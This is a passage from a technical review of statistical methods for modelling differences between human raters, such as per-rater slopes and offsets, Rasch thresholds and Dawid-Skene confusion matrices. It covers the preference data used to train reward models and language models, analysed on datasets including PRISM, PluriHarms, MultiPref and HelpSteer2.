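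In the hate-speech study, Sachdeva and Boudol fitted one scale to the language models' ratings and another to human ratings. The two scales ranked the comments very similarly (rank correlation 0.916). But when they let each model's severity vary with the group a comment targeted, 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than their overall severity predicted, and generally did so less readily for comments about gay people. So a model could rank a comment about one group above an equally hateful comment about another. Extra terms can correct for this, but only along divisions the researcher has thought to include.

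A rater's severity may also change over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual models ignore the order in which a rater sees items, although raters may drift during an assessment or compare each item with earlier ones.

### Linking raters through shared items

Thresholds are comparable only if something connects the raters, most simply a set of linking items that both have judged. When the strict and lenient raters in the example disagree about an item, the strict rater is e² = 7.4 times as likely as the lenient one to call it harmful. This ratio is the same for every item because θ cancels out, so we can estimate the gap between their thresholds without knowing how harmful the items are. If they disagree on 84 shared items, with the strict rater calling 74 of them harmful and the lenient rater the other 10, the estimated gap is log(74/10)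 = 2.0.

Only the disagreements contribute to this estimate, so the raters may need to rate many of the same items. With 84 disagreements, the standard error is still about 0.34. Errors accumulate when two raters are linked only through a third. If each link has a standard error of about 0.34, the standard error of the gap between the two raters is about 0.48.

The calculation also needs disagreements in both directions. If the lenient rater never called anything harmful that the strict rater had passed, the estimated gap would be infinite. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) describes a similar problem in an Olympic figure-skating dataset. The top five performances received only 58s and 59s out of 60, and none of the other 75 received more than 58. The scores show that the top five were better, but not by how much. Linacre had analysed the data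 many times over ten years before noticing the problem.

Not every rater has to judge every item. *Judging Plans and Facets*, a guide to designing rating exercises, describes a set of 1,152 essay ratings and a reduced plan that uses 180 ratings to link the same kinds of elements. The reduced plan's estimates are less precise, but they remain on one scale.

### When each rater sees a different kind of item

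Suppose one vet rates only claims about drug doses and calls 73% of them harmful, while another rates only claims about study methods and calls 27% harmful. The vets may share the same threshold and the dose claims may be two units more harmful, or the claims may be equally harmful and the second vet's threshold may be two units higher. Since the model uses only θ − τ, both explanations give the same probabilities, and more ratings of the same kind would not show which is correct.

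Researchers can restore a common scale by assuming, as Linacre mentions, that the groups of items are equally good on average or that the groups of raters are equally lenient. Random assignment makes either assumption more plausible, but here the vets were assigned by topic. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for Rasch software, suggests adding made-up ratings with very small weights. Those ratings would then determine how the two vets' scales compare.

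Uneven assignment also affects AI judges. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, simulated evaluations of 30 language models. Under several uneven schedules, simple score averages were much less accurate than a statistical model that estimated judges' severity and other biases, even with the largest samples tested.

A reward model can also link raters. Instead of estimating a separate θ for every response, the developer sets θ = r(text), where r is the reward model's score, and trains r together with each rater's thresholds. Two raters then don't need to judge the same responses. If they judge similar ones, the reward model predicts similar scores, and their thresholds account for any consistent difference in labels. This works only if the predictions are good enough, because an error that mainly affects one rater's items will look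 like a difference in strictness.

Similarity between responses can't put two groups of raters on one scale if the groups judge different kinds of text. HelpSteer3's multilingual prompts all went to one company's raters, and a reward model can easily tell which language a response is in. If the model added 1 to the score of every multilingual response and the thresholds of all the multilingual raters also rose by 1, no predicted label would change. The data can't determine that constant unless the two companies' raters judge some of the same kind of material.

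The missing constant matters little if it applies equally to every response to a prompt, since training usually compares those responses with one another. It matters when different raters rate different responses to the same prompt. If one team rates refusals and another rates full answers, the constant can determine whether the reward model prefers a refusal to an answer, even though neither team has compared the two.

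## Scores from 0 to 100 in PRISM: a slope and an offset for each rater

Separate thresholds on a 100-point scale would take 99 numbers per rater. A straight line takes two, an offset for how high the rater's scores usually are and a slope for how much they rise as responses get better. *PEBS* fits such a line for each rater in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message, and up to four models replied. The person scored each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two replies at every later turn. The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the rater that number. The dataset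 has 68,371 scores, each with a pseudonymous identifier that links it to the same person's other scores.

The researchers chose a slider because scores can be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. They accept that slider scores are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people. They also gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so each rater decided what a 70 meant. Because people wrote their own messages, few replies have scores from more than one person, so the raters' scales have to be connected through a reward model.

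### Fitting and shrinking the lines

The reward model in *PEBS* is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, trained on preference pairs from PRISM. On pairs from people left out of its training, it gives the preferred reply the higher score 64% of the time. The method keeps this model fixed and predicts rater j's score for response x as

s_j(x) = α_j r(x) + β_j + error,

where r(x) is the reward model's score, α_j is the rater's slope and β_j is the offset. Ordinary least squares finds the line that best fits each rater's scores.

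Before fitting a rater's line, the method subtracts the average reward score of the replies that rater saw from each of their reward scores, which makes the offset β_j the average of the scores the rater gave. A rater can therefore have a high offset because they are lenient or because they happened to see better replies.

A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, so the method moves it towards the average line. This is called shrinkage. The final slope is ω times the rater's own slope plus (1 − ω) times the average slope, with

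ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The weight ω minimises the expected squared error, ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ². The first term comes from noise in the rater's own estimate, and the second from treating the rater as average. The offset has its own ω, calculated in the same way.

On PRISM, τ² is about 26 for slopes and 116 for offsets, and scores scatter around the lines with a standard deviation of 23.5. Suppose a rater has scored six replies whose reward scores have a variance of 1. Then V is 23.5²/6 = 92 for both the slope and the offset, so ω is 0.22 for the slope and 0.56 for the offset. If the average line is 65 + 10r and the rater's own line is 85 + 20r, the shrunken line is about 76 + 12r. For a reply with r = 1, the average line predicts 75, the shrunken line predicts 88, and the rater's own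 line predicts 105, which is above the maximum score of 100.

With six scores, the rater's own offset is more accurate than the average offset (expected squared error of 92 versus 116), but the rater's own slope is much less accurate than the average slope (92 versus 26). Shrinkage reduces the errors to 51 for the offset and 20 for the slope. With 60 scores, the weights on the rater's own estimates rise to 0.93 for the offset and 0.74 for the slope.

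Shrinkage has the largest effect on the lines of raters with few scores. If those raters come mainly from under-represented groups, as *PEBS* warns, the method will understate how much they differ from everyone else.

### Results on PRISM

The main test used 1,394 raters with at least six scores each. It repeatedly fitted the lines to four-fifths of each rater's scores and predicted the rest.

| Method | Root mean squared error, in points |
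|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One common line | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrunken lines have 8.6% less error than the common line. Most of that reduction comes from fitting a separate line for each rater, and shrinkage contributes 0.4 percentage points. Shrinkage matters more for raters with few scores. Without it, separate lines match the common line only once each rater has about 20 scores, while shrunken lines beat it from five. At around three scores, shrunken lines do worse than the common line. With the right variances they shouldn't, on average, so the variance estimates are probably poor when there is so little data.

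The random split also makes the task easier, because replies from one conversation can appear in both the fitting and the test data. When the test held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.9%. About a third of the original gain therefore seems to come from scores being similar within a conversation, which does little to help predict how the rater will score a new one. On this harder test, P-GenRM, which groups raters into learned types, achieved 8.1%.

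Most of the gain comes from offsets, which alone reduce the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for slopes alone. The gain from offsets persists even if the reward scores are shuffled, since it only requires knowing whether a rater usually gives high or low scores. This helps predict a rater's next score but doesn't show which replies are better.

### PluriHarms and the Llama failures

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether offsets reflect the raters themselves. In that study, 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. Every prompt is a linking item for all 100 raters, so a high offset can't mean that someone saw a more harmful set of prompts.

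Shrunken lines reduced the error on PluriHarms by 9.7%, slightly more than on PRISM. Using only offsets or only slopes gave worse predictions than the common line. *PEBS* takes this as evidence that the method needs both, but it could also be a side effect of separating them. Suppose reward scores are around 10 and a rater's line is 20 + 5r, so the rater's typical score is 70. Keeping the offset of 20 but switching to a common slope of 3 lowers the prediction to 50. Subtracting the average from the reward scores first should prevent this, so the result remains puzzling.

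A line also gives each rater one slope for all kinds of harm. Li and colleagues found small but statistically significant differences, by politics and other traits, in how much weight people give to particular harms, such as harm to children. They also had GPT-5 predict 50 of a person's ratings, using that person's other 100 as examples. Its average error was 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 when the examples showed the group's mean ratings instead. Unlike a line, this method can pick up differences in criteria, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from them.

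In a test on HelpSteer2, the method failed on some models in the Llama family. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the test treated each of the dataset's five quality attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as a rater. With reward models trained only on coherence scores, shrunken lines reduced the error in predicting coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The error fell by 20% for Mistral-Small, but the confidence interval included zero.

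The two failing models gave nearly the same coherence score to everything. This makes a slope hard to estimate, because V grows as the variance of the reward scores shrinks. When the researcher trained the models on verbosity instead, the error in predicting coherence fell by 42–43% for all four. The method also worked with a smaller Llama model on the human ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, so the failures probably come more from particular reward models than from how people use a scale.

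### Why the order stays the same

A rater's line can't change the order in which the reward model ranks two responses for that rater, as long as the slope is positive:

[α_j r(a) + β_j] − [α_j r(b) + β_j] = α_j [r(a) − r(b)].

If α_j > 0, both sides have the same sign as r(a) − r(b), so the same response wins.

This is why accuracy on PRISM pairs was 0.6834 with both the common line and the shrunken lines. One of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope (−0.33), which reverses that rater's order, but this affected too few pairs to change the accuracy to four decimal places. Replacing the lines with strictly increasing curves wouldn't change the accuracy either, because such curves also preserve order.

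Converting scores to rewards can reverse their order when they come from different raters. Suppose rater A's line is 75 + 10r and rater B's is 50 + 10r. If A gives one reply 80 and B gives another 70, solving for r puts A's reply at 0.5 and B's at 2, so the reply with the lower score is the better one. A developer needs this conversion to pool scores, but it is very noisy. When the slope is 10, an error of 23 points in a score becomes an error of 2.3 units of reward, although the reward scores in the earlier example have a standard deviation of only 1.

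### Which training losses benefit

Fitting a slope and an offset for each rater can help when a developer trains a reward model to predict scores by minimising squared error. Without them, training treats the difference between a lenient rater's 80 and a strict rater's 60 as a difference between the responses.

Fitting a slope and an offset for each rater helps less with the Bradley-Terry loss, because the offset cancels in the equation above and only the slope changes the score gap. *PEBS* reports a 5.7% lower Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of pairs produced the gain. *PEBS* attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets, but the same rater scores both replies in a PRISM pair, so the gain must come from the slopes.

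In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving too far from the original language model. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the optimal model's probability for each response is then proportional to the original probability times exp(r/λ). Replacing r with α_j r + β_j multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, exp(β_j/λ), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The slope has the same effect as dividing λ by α_j. GRPO rescales the rewards, which removes the slope's effect too. A single rater's slope and offset can therefore change how far training moves the language model, but not which responses it favours.

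*PEBS* also relabelled PRISM's preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained language models on the new labels. Accuracy on pairs from new people rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But the corrected and uncorrected rewards pick the same winner in every pair, except for the rater with the negative slope. The improvement probably came from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's more consistent ones, which doesn't require a separate slope and offset for each rater.

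### Rationality parameters

A more common way to represent differences between raters is to give each a "rationality" or reliability parameter that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fitted a version of this model to PRISM, predicting rationality from traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. A rater with zero rationality chooses at random, and one with negative rationality tends to prefer the worse response. To fit the model, the researchers turned the scores from opening turns into 42,306 pairs, which discards the offsets.

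Rationality also combines slope and scatter, which scores can separate. A rater with a slope of 5 and a scatter of 10 points picks the better reply as often as one with a slope of 10 and a scatter of 20, because choices depend only on the ratio of slope to scatter. Choices therefore can't distinguish a careful rater who uses a narrow part of the slider from a careless one who uses all of it.

A rater's rationality, β, also does not determine where a grade begins. Suppose two raters pass responses of reward r with probability σ(βr), where β is 1 for one rater and 3 for the other. At r = 1 they pass 73% and 95% of responses, but at r = 0 both pass half. Changing β makes the transition from fail to pass sharper or more gradual, but the pass mark stays at r = 0. Modelling a stricter rater, whose pass mark is at r = 2, requires a separate threshold.

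Raters' traits are a poor substitute for individual estimates. The rationality model's estimates were higher for people aged 55–64 and for those somewhat familiar with language models. The very narrow confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the theory treats the pairs as independent although each person contributed about 28. When *PEBS* compared raters' slopes and offsets with six traits, only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

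### When raters contradict themselves

All these methods assume that raters have stable habits. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this by comparing the scores that the same person gave to similar items. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

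A stable map predicts the same score each time a rater sees the same item, so it can't account for these gaps. In PluriHarms, the average gap between similar prompts was 16.3 points. Any map that gives both prompts the same score must be off by at least half the gap on average, or about 8 points. That would be a large part of GPT-5's 19.5-point error, but it overstates the raters' inconsistency, because the researchers judged that four of their seven pairs differed in harm. For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the gaps were above 15 points and 17% were above 30.

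The PRISM figures are harder to interpret because two of them seem to conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average gap of 23.7 points across all similar pairs, with a standard deviation of 22.2. If those gaps are random error, a single score has an error of about 23 points, which is almost exactly the error that remains after shrinkage, so no stable map could do much better. But they also report that 80% of the gaps were below 15 points. For both figures to be right, the other gaps would have to average at least 59 points, and the gaps in the 44 identical cases averaged only 35. If the 80% is right and the average is too high, there is more room for improvement, for instance by letting a rater's line vary by topic.

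In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harmful-or-harmless verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may arise because someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model would not solve the problem, because an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. An offset for each rater would absorb the 13-point difference whether those raters sincerely considered the prompts less harmful or were answering carelessly, but a developer may want to keep the first kind of rating and discard the second.

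## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: confusion matrices in preference training

If several people have judged each pair of responses, a developer can look for careless raters without asking anyone to judge the same pair twice. The Dawid-Skene model can estimate each rater's errors from the pattern of agreement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to preference data in a method called RGPO. RGPO reduces every judgement to worse, tie or better and fits a 3×3 confusion matrix for each rater. It then trains a language model on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

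### Two datasets with several raters per pair

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, giving 41,844 judgements from 227 raters. A rater could call either response clearly or slightly better, or declare a tie. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

HelpSteer2 has scores for single responses as well as the comparisons described earlier. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 people through Scale AI to score responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The original release contained only combined scores. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual scores, including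 those for pairs that the original release had left out because raters disagreed too much. Huang and colleagues use 11,824 of these pairs.

The individual scores don't include rater identities, so RGPO uses each score's position in the list in place of an identity, which reduces about 1,000 people to six nominal raters.

Many of the disagreements look like differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of pairs on which raters had preferred different responses. Response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed or minded less, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

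### From judgements to training weights

RGPO has five steps.

1. Reduce each judgement to three labels. For MultiPref, this merges "slightly better" with "clearly better". For HelpSteer2, it means subtracting one response's score from the other's and keeping only the sign.
2. Fit the Dawid-Skene model by expectation-maximisation. Each rater's matrix has six free entries, so MultiPref's 227 raters need 1,362, and the class prior adds two.
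3. Give each pair its most probable true label, and drop the pairs whose most probable label is a tie.
4. Give each rater a reliability score, the mean of the three diagonal entries of the matrix.
5. Weight each remaining pair by agreement. Ignore the tie votes, count each other vote in proportion to the rater's reliability score, and let P be the resulting share for response A. The agreement is s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P), which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The pair's weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), with λ normally set to 1.

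The weight multiplies the pair's training loss. The main experiments use three losses, including that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but computes a response's score from the language model, as β log(new probability / original probability), where β is a constant.

The weights vary less than one might expect. If five equally reliable raters split three to two on a pair, s is 0.03 and the weight is 0.51. A unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, so the disputed pair still counts 58% as much.

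### What three labels leave out

Merging "slightly" and "clearly" is a nested translation map. Camilleri and Williams used such a map to combine coarse and fine ratings without losing the detail in the fine ones. RGPO uses it to remove that detail from everyone's ratings, although MultiPref's raters all had the same five labels and nothing needed translating. The merger saves parameters, since a five-label confusion matrix has 20 free entries. An ordered logit with symmetric thresholds would need only two parameters per rater and would keep all five labels, but it would assume that raters rank the pairs in the same order.

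In HelpSteer2, the same person scored both responses, so taking the difference between the two scores cancels that rater's offset. But converting ratings into plain preferences, in HelpSteer2 or elsewhere, discards the size of the gap and gives two equally excellent responses the same label as two equally useless ones.

How strongly raters say they prefer a response carries some information. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 by holding out one rater at a time. The held-out rater agreed with the others' preference 3.65 percentage points more often when the others had expressed it strongly. We would expect no difference if "slightly" and "clearly" meant the same thing.

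The loss may be small if the developer only wants to rank responses. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. Measuring strength by the raters' own "slight" and "clear" labels raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Measuring it by how many of the four raters agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points. This supports RGPO's use of agreement, although ResponseRank counted all raters equally. These results can't show how much information about preference strength the merger discards, because the benchmark tests only which response scores higher.

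Dropping ties also loses information about how large the gap in quality is. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models but 21.1% for closely matched pairs, so ties are evidence that the gap is small.

### Why merging labels raises agreement

Merging labels can only raise raw agreement or leave it unchanged, because raters who gave the same fine label still agree and some who gave different labels may start to. For example, two raters who choose at random among MultiPref's five labels, without looking at the responses, agree 20% of the time. Reducing the labels to worse, tie and better raises their agreement to 36%.

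A senseless merger would raise agreement just as much. If a researcher merged the two "clearly better" labels, regardless of which response they favoured, and did the same with the two "slightly better" labels, the random raters would again agree 36% of the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance agreement and can fall after a merger, but a high kappa still shows only that raters agree.

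In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) ran this kind of check on a different task, using two runs of a language model to label the steps of customer-service conversations. The runs' labels overlapped by 0.982 with 24 labels and by 0.986 with a single label for everything, even though the single label gives no information about what happened in a step. Evidence for merging labels therefore has to come from something other than overlap, such as a test like the one on HelpSteer3, which checks whether the labels to be merged predict the same judgements from other people.

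There seems to be no published test of whether one fixed translation map fits preference data better than another. The closest work is by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. They used fixed cutoffs to turn its score gaps into labels. A gap below 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and a larger one is a significant preference. On MultiPref, this model chose the preferred response about as often as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model (66.4% and 66.3%). It was better at detecting pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite responses, with an AUROC of 0.615 against 0.458, where 0.5 is chance. But Zhang and colleagues used the same cutoffs for all raters, and they compared the model with other kinds of reward model, not with other cutoffs.

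*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses coarse labels to fix the scale of a similar model. Preferences alone can't do this, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The researchers prove that two known thresholds on the quality of single responses are enough. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold at 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding one at 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. But the coarse labels in their experiments on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 came from cutting numerical scores at chosen points. No rater used the coarse rubric, so the experiments can't show whether a map describes how people use such a rubric.

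A simple test on MultiPref would be to hide the strength of half the raters' preferences, fit one model with the correct merger of labels and another with a wrong one, and compare how well the two models predict the hidden strengths.

### One score for different kinds of error

RGPO's reliability score can be the same for raters who make very different errors. A cautious rater might call 60% of real differences ties, but never reverse a preference and always recognise a real tie. The diagonal entries of this rater's confusion matrix are 0.4, 1 and 0.4, so the score is 0.6. An erratic rater who is right 60% of the time in every class, and divides the errors evenly between the other two labels, also scores 0.6.

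| | Cautious rater | Erratic rater |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference: right | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Real difference: called a tie | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Real difference: reversed | 0 | 0.2 |
| Real tie: recognised | 1 | 0.6 |
| Reliability score | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When there is a real difference and both raters name a winner, the cautious rater is always right, while the erratic rater is wrong a quarter of the time. RGPO computes its agreement weights only from votes that name a winner, but it counts these two raters' votes equally.

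Suppose the cautious rater prefers A and two erratic raters prefer B. According to the confusion matrices, A must be better, because the cautious rater never prefers the worse response and never reports a preference when the two are tied. RGPO would label the pair correctly but give it a weight of only 0.54, because two of the three equally weighted votes went to B.

On another pair, the two erratic raters prefer A and the cautious rater calls it a tie. If the three true labels are equally common, the probability that A is better is 0.77. RGPO drops the tie vote, counts two votes for A and none for B, and gives the pair the maximum weight of 0.88. This pair gets a larger weight than the previous one even though its label is less certain.

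The score also gives too much weight to raters who guess. A guesser's confusion matrix has identical rows, so its diagonal entries add up to 1 and the score is one-third. The mean score on MultiPref was 0.646, so a guesser's vote, which carries no information, would count about half as much as an average rater's.

A developer could avoid these problems by weighting each pair by the probability of its inferred label, which the model has already calculated from the full matrices. That probability can be too high, since Singer and colleagues found Dawid-Skene overconfident on real data. A smaller change would be to keep RGPO's formula but score each rater by how often their non-tie votes are right.

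Scores of this kind cannot separate unusual taste from carelessness. A rater who consistently prefers shorter answers than everyone else will disagree with the majority and get a low score. Scores are also unstable for raters who judged few pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute most of MultiPref's scores below 0.4 to this instability.

### Where the extra ties come from

When every vote counted equally, 12.27% of MultiPref's pairs and 11.71% of HelpSteer2's were ties. RGPO's estimates raised these shares to 29.03% and 31.90%. Huang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the method finds ambiguous pairs on which simple voting forces a decision.

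The model can infer a tie that no rater reported. Suppose four similar raters are right about 80% of real differences, and their errors are split evenly between "tie" and the wrong response. For real ties, they say "tie" 30% of the time and choose each response 35% of the time. These raters have a reliability score of 0.63, close to MultiPref's average. Suppose also that 30% of pairs are truly ties and the rest are divided evenly between the two preferences. If two raters choose each response, the probability of a tie is 0.50 and the probability of each preference is 0.25. A tie is the most likely class because raters choose opposite responses more often when the pair is truly tied.

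The inferred ties can therefore mix pairs that people found equally good with pairs on which they had strong, opposite preferences, and RGPO drops both. Zhang and colleagues found raters with significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's. When half the raters strongly prefer each response, a score gap near zero matches none of their views, though it would be accurate if they were all indifferent.

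MultiPref also contains evidence that the splits between raters aren't just mistakes. Its raters compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs where one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Raters chose the weaker response overall in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when their own judgements of the criteria determined which was weaker, and in 28.8% of the same cases when the average of the other raters' judgements did. Most raters thus chose consistently with their own view of the criteria, but disagreed about how well the responses met them. The 0.6% may exaggerate this consistency, because a rater who has already picked a favourite may rate it higher on every criterion.

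### Gains and losses

Huang and colleagues trained two base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO, SimPO and IPO. SimPO scores a response by its average log probability per token, and IPO pushes the score gap between the two responses towards a fixed target. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult queries. On both, a language model judge compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures below correct for the judge's bias towards longer answers.

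| Training data | Base model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2: ordinary | AlpacaEval 2: RGPO | Arena-Hard: ordinary | Arena-Hard: RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama | DPO | 35.6 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| MultiPref | Llama | SimPO | 60.5 | 63.3 | 36.1 | 37.6 |
| MultiPref | Llama | IPO | 42.0 | 42.9 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| MultiPref | Qwen | DPO | 50.8 | 52.0 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| MultiPref | Qwen | SimPO | 73.1 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
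| MultiPref | Qwen | IPO | 54.6 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | DPO | 28.8 | 31.8 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | SimPO | 28.6 | 40.3 | 6.1 | 26.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | IPO | 38.7 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | DPO | 44.3 | 46.4 | 74.8 | 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | SimPO | 31.0 | 38.5 | 56.7 | 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | IPO | 47.6 | 48.2 | 76.4 | 78.5 |

RGPO raised all twelve length-corrected AlpacaEval figures and ten of the twelve Arena-Hard figures. It lowered the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen trained on HelpSteer2 by about half a point with both DPO and IPO.

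RGPO's largest gains came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had made the models much worse. Llama won 36.9% of its Arena-Hard comparisons before any preference training. SimPO cut that to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it only to 26.1%. Qwen's AlpacaEval figure was 49.1% before preference training, higher than after any training on HelpSteer2, with or without RGPO.

Huang and colleagues also tested the inferred labels and the agreement weights separately, using Llama with DPO on MultiPref. Training with the inferred labels alone gave 37.5 on AlpacaEval and 45.4 on Arena-Hard, so the labels account for more than half of the gain on both. Training with the weights alone gave 35.8 and 42.5, which is barely better than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval and worse on Arena-Hard.

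Even the gain from the labels may not come from identifying reliable raters. The extra ties removed 19% of MultiPref's training pairs, and the ablation doesn't separate the effect of removing them from that of relabelling winners. A useful control would drop the same number of pairs by a simpler rule, such as dropping those with the closest votes. The nearest comparison to this control, which scored 36.1 and 45.2, removed only the 4% of judgements that raters had marked as guesses or as lacking confidence. The smaller number of pairs also explains most of RGPO's shorter training time, which fell by 19% per epoch with DPO on Llama. Huang and colleagues attribute that saving to cleaner supervision.

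The weights' contribution is even less certain. Using s directly as the weight gives disputed pairs almost no influence, and the AlpacaEval score was 35.5, the same as without RGPO. Larger values of λ make the weights more equal. Raising λ from 2.5 to 3 hardly changes them (the maximum falls from 0.69 to 0.66), yet the AlpacaEval score rose from 36.4 to 39.1, which is about as large as RGPO's whole gain over DPO. The paper lists only one random seed, so chance differences between training runs could explain much of either increase.

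The differences between HelpSteer2's stand-in raters may also come partly from which responses they rated. If each position in the list contained a random mix of the same 1,000 people, the six confusion matrices would be nearly identical and the reliability scores would be useless. But the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and the fourth and fifth stand-ins scored the two responses further apart. Huang and colleagues take such differences as evidence of different rating behaviour. However, HelpSteer2 recruited a fourth and fifth rater only when the first three disagreed. If the list preserves the order of collection, those stand-ins differ at least partly because the responses they rated were more disputed.

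### What win rates can show about a latent preference

Win rates can rise even when a method has no way of telling raters apart. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each rater a single reliability η, the probability that a label is correct. Instead of comparing raters with one another, they compare each label with the language model's own prediction. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p of being better, the probability that the label is correct is

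w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

With p = 0.3 and η = 0.9, w is 0.79, so the label keeps most of its influence even though the model predicts the opposite preference. Training then uses these probabilities to update the language model and sets each rater's η to the average w of that rater's labels.

On MultiPref, the method raised Llama's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. On a dataset without rater identities, it raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. There it treated all labels as the work of one rater, so the gain can't have come from learning which raters were more reliable.

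The judges used to compute win rates are also poor at recognising ties and disagreements. Zhang and colleagues gave MultiPref pairs to a language model with Arena-Hard's judging instructions. The model named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed, 73.8% of those on which they disagreed, and 42.6% of those that most raters had called ties. A model that had correctly learned where people are indifferent or divided would therefore get little credit for it from such a judge.

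A judge may also favour one group of raters. Jha tested three language models that agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with its experts. If RGPO's estimates moved the training labels towards the crowdworkers' preferences, the win rate could rise for that reason alone.

Jha compared MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Yet when Jha ranked the six language models that had written the responses, both groups' labels gave exactly the same order. An overall ranking can therefore hide differences on individual pairs that would change what a reward model learns.

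A more direct test is whether a method can recover errors of known size. Cao and colleagues corrupted copies of GPT-4o's preference labels at various rates and found that the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. This shows that their algorithm can measure how often a rater is wrong when the errors are random. A similar test of RGPO would need simulated raters who make different kinds of error, including cautious ones who overuse ties and erratic ones who reverse preferences. On real data, a developer could hold out one of MultiPref's four judgements per pair and check whether the fitted matrices predict it better than a simple vote does.

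## Label sets that overlap without nesting

Programs can act as raters too. In programmatic weak supervision, a developer writes simple rules that label data, and a model in the Dawid-Skene tradition estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree. Such models used to require every rule to assign a single class. They could not use a rule that looks for the word "president" in news articles, because the word appears in both politics and business articles.

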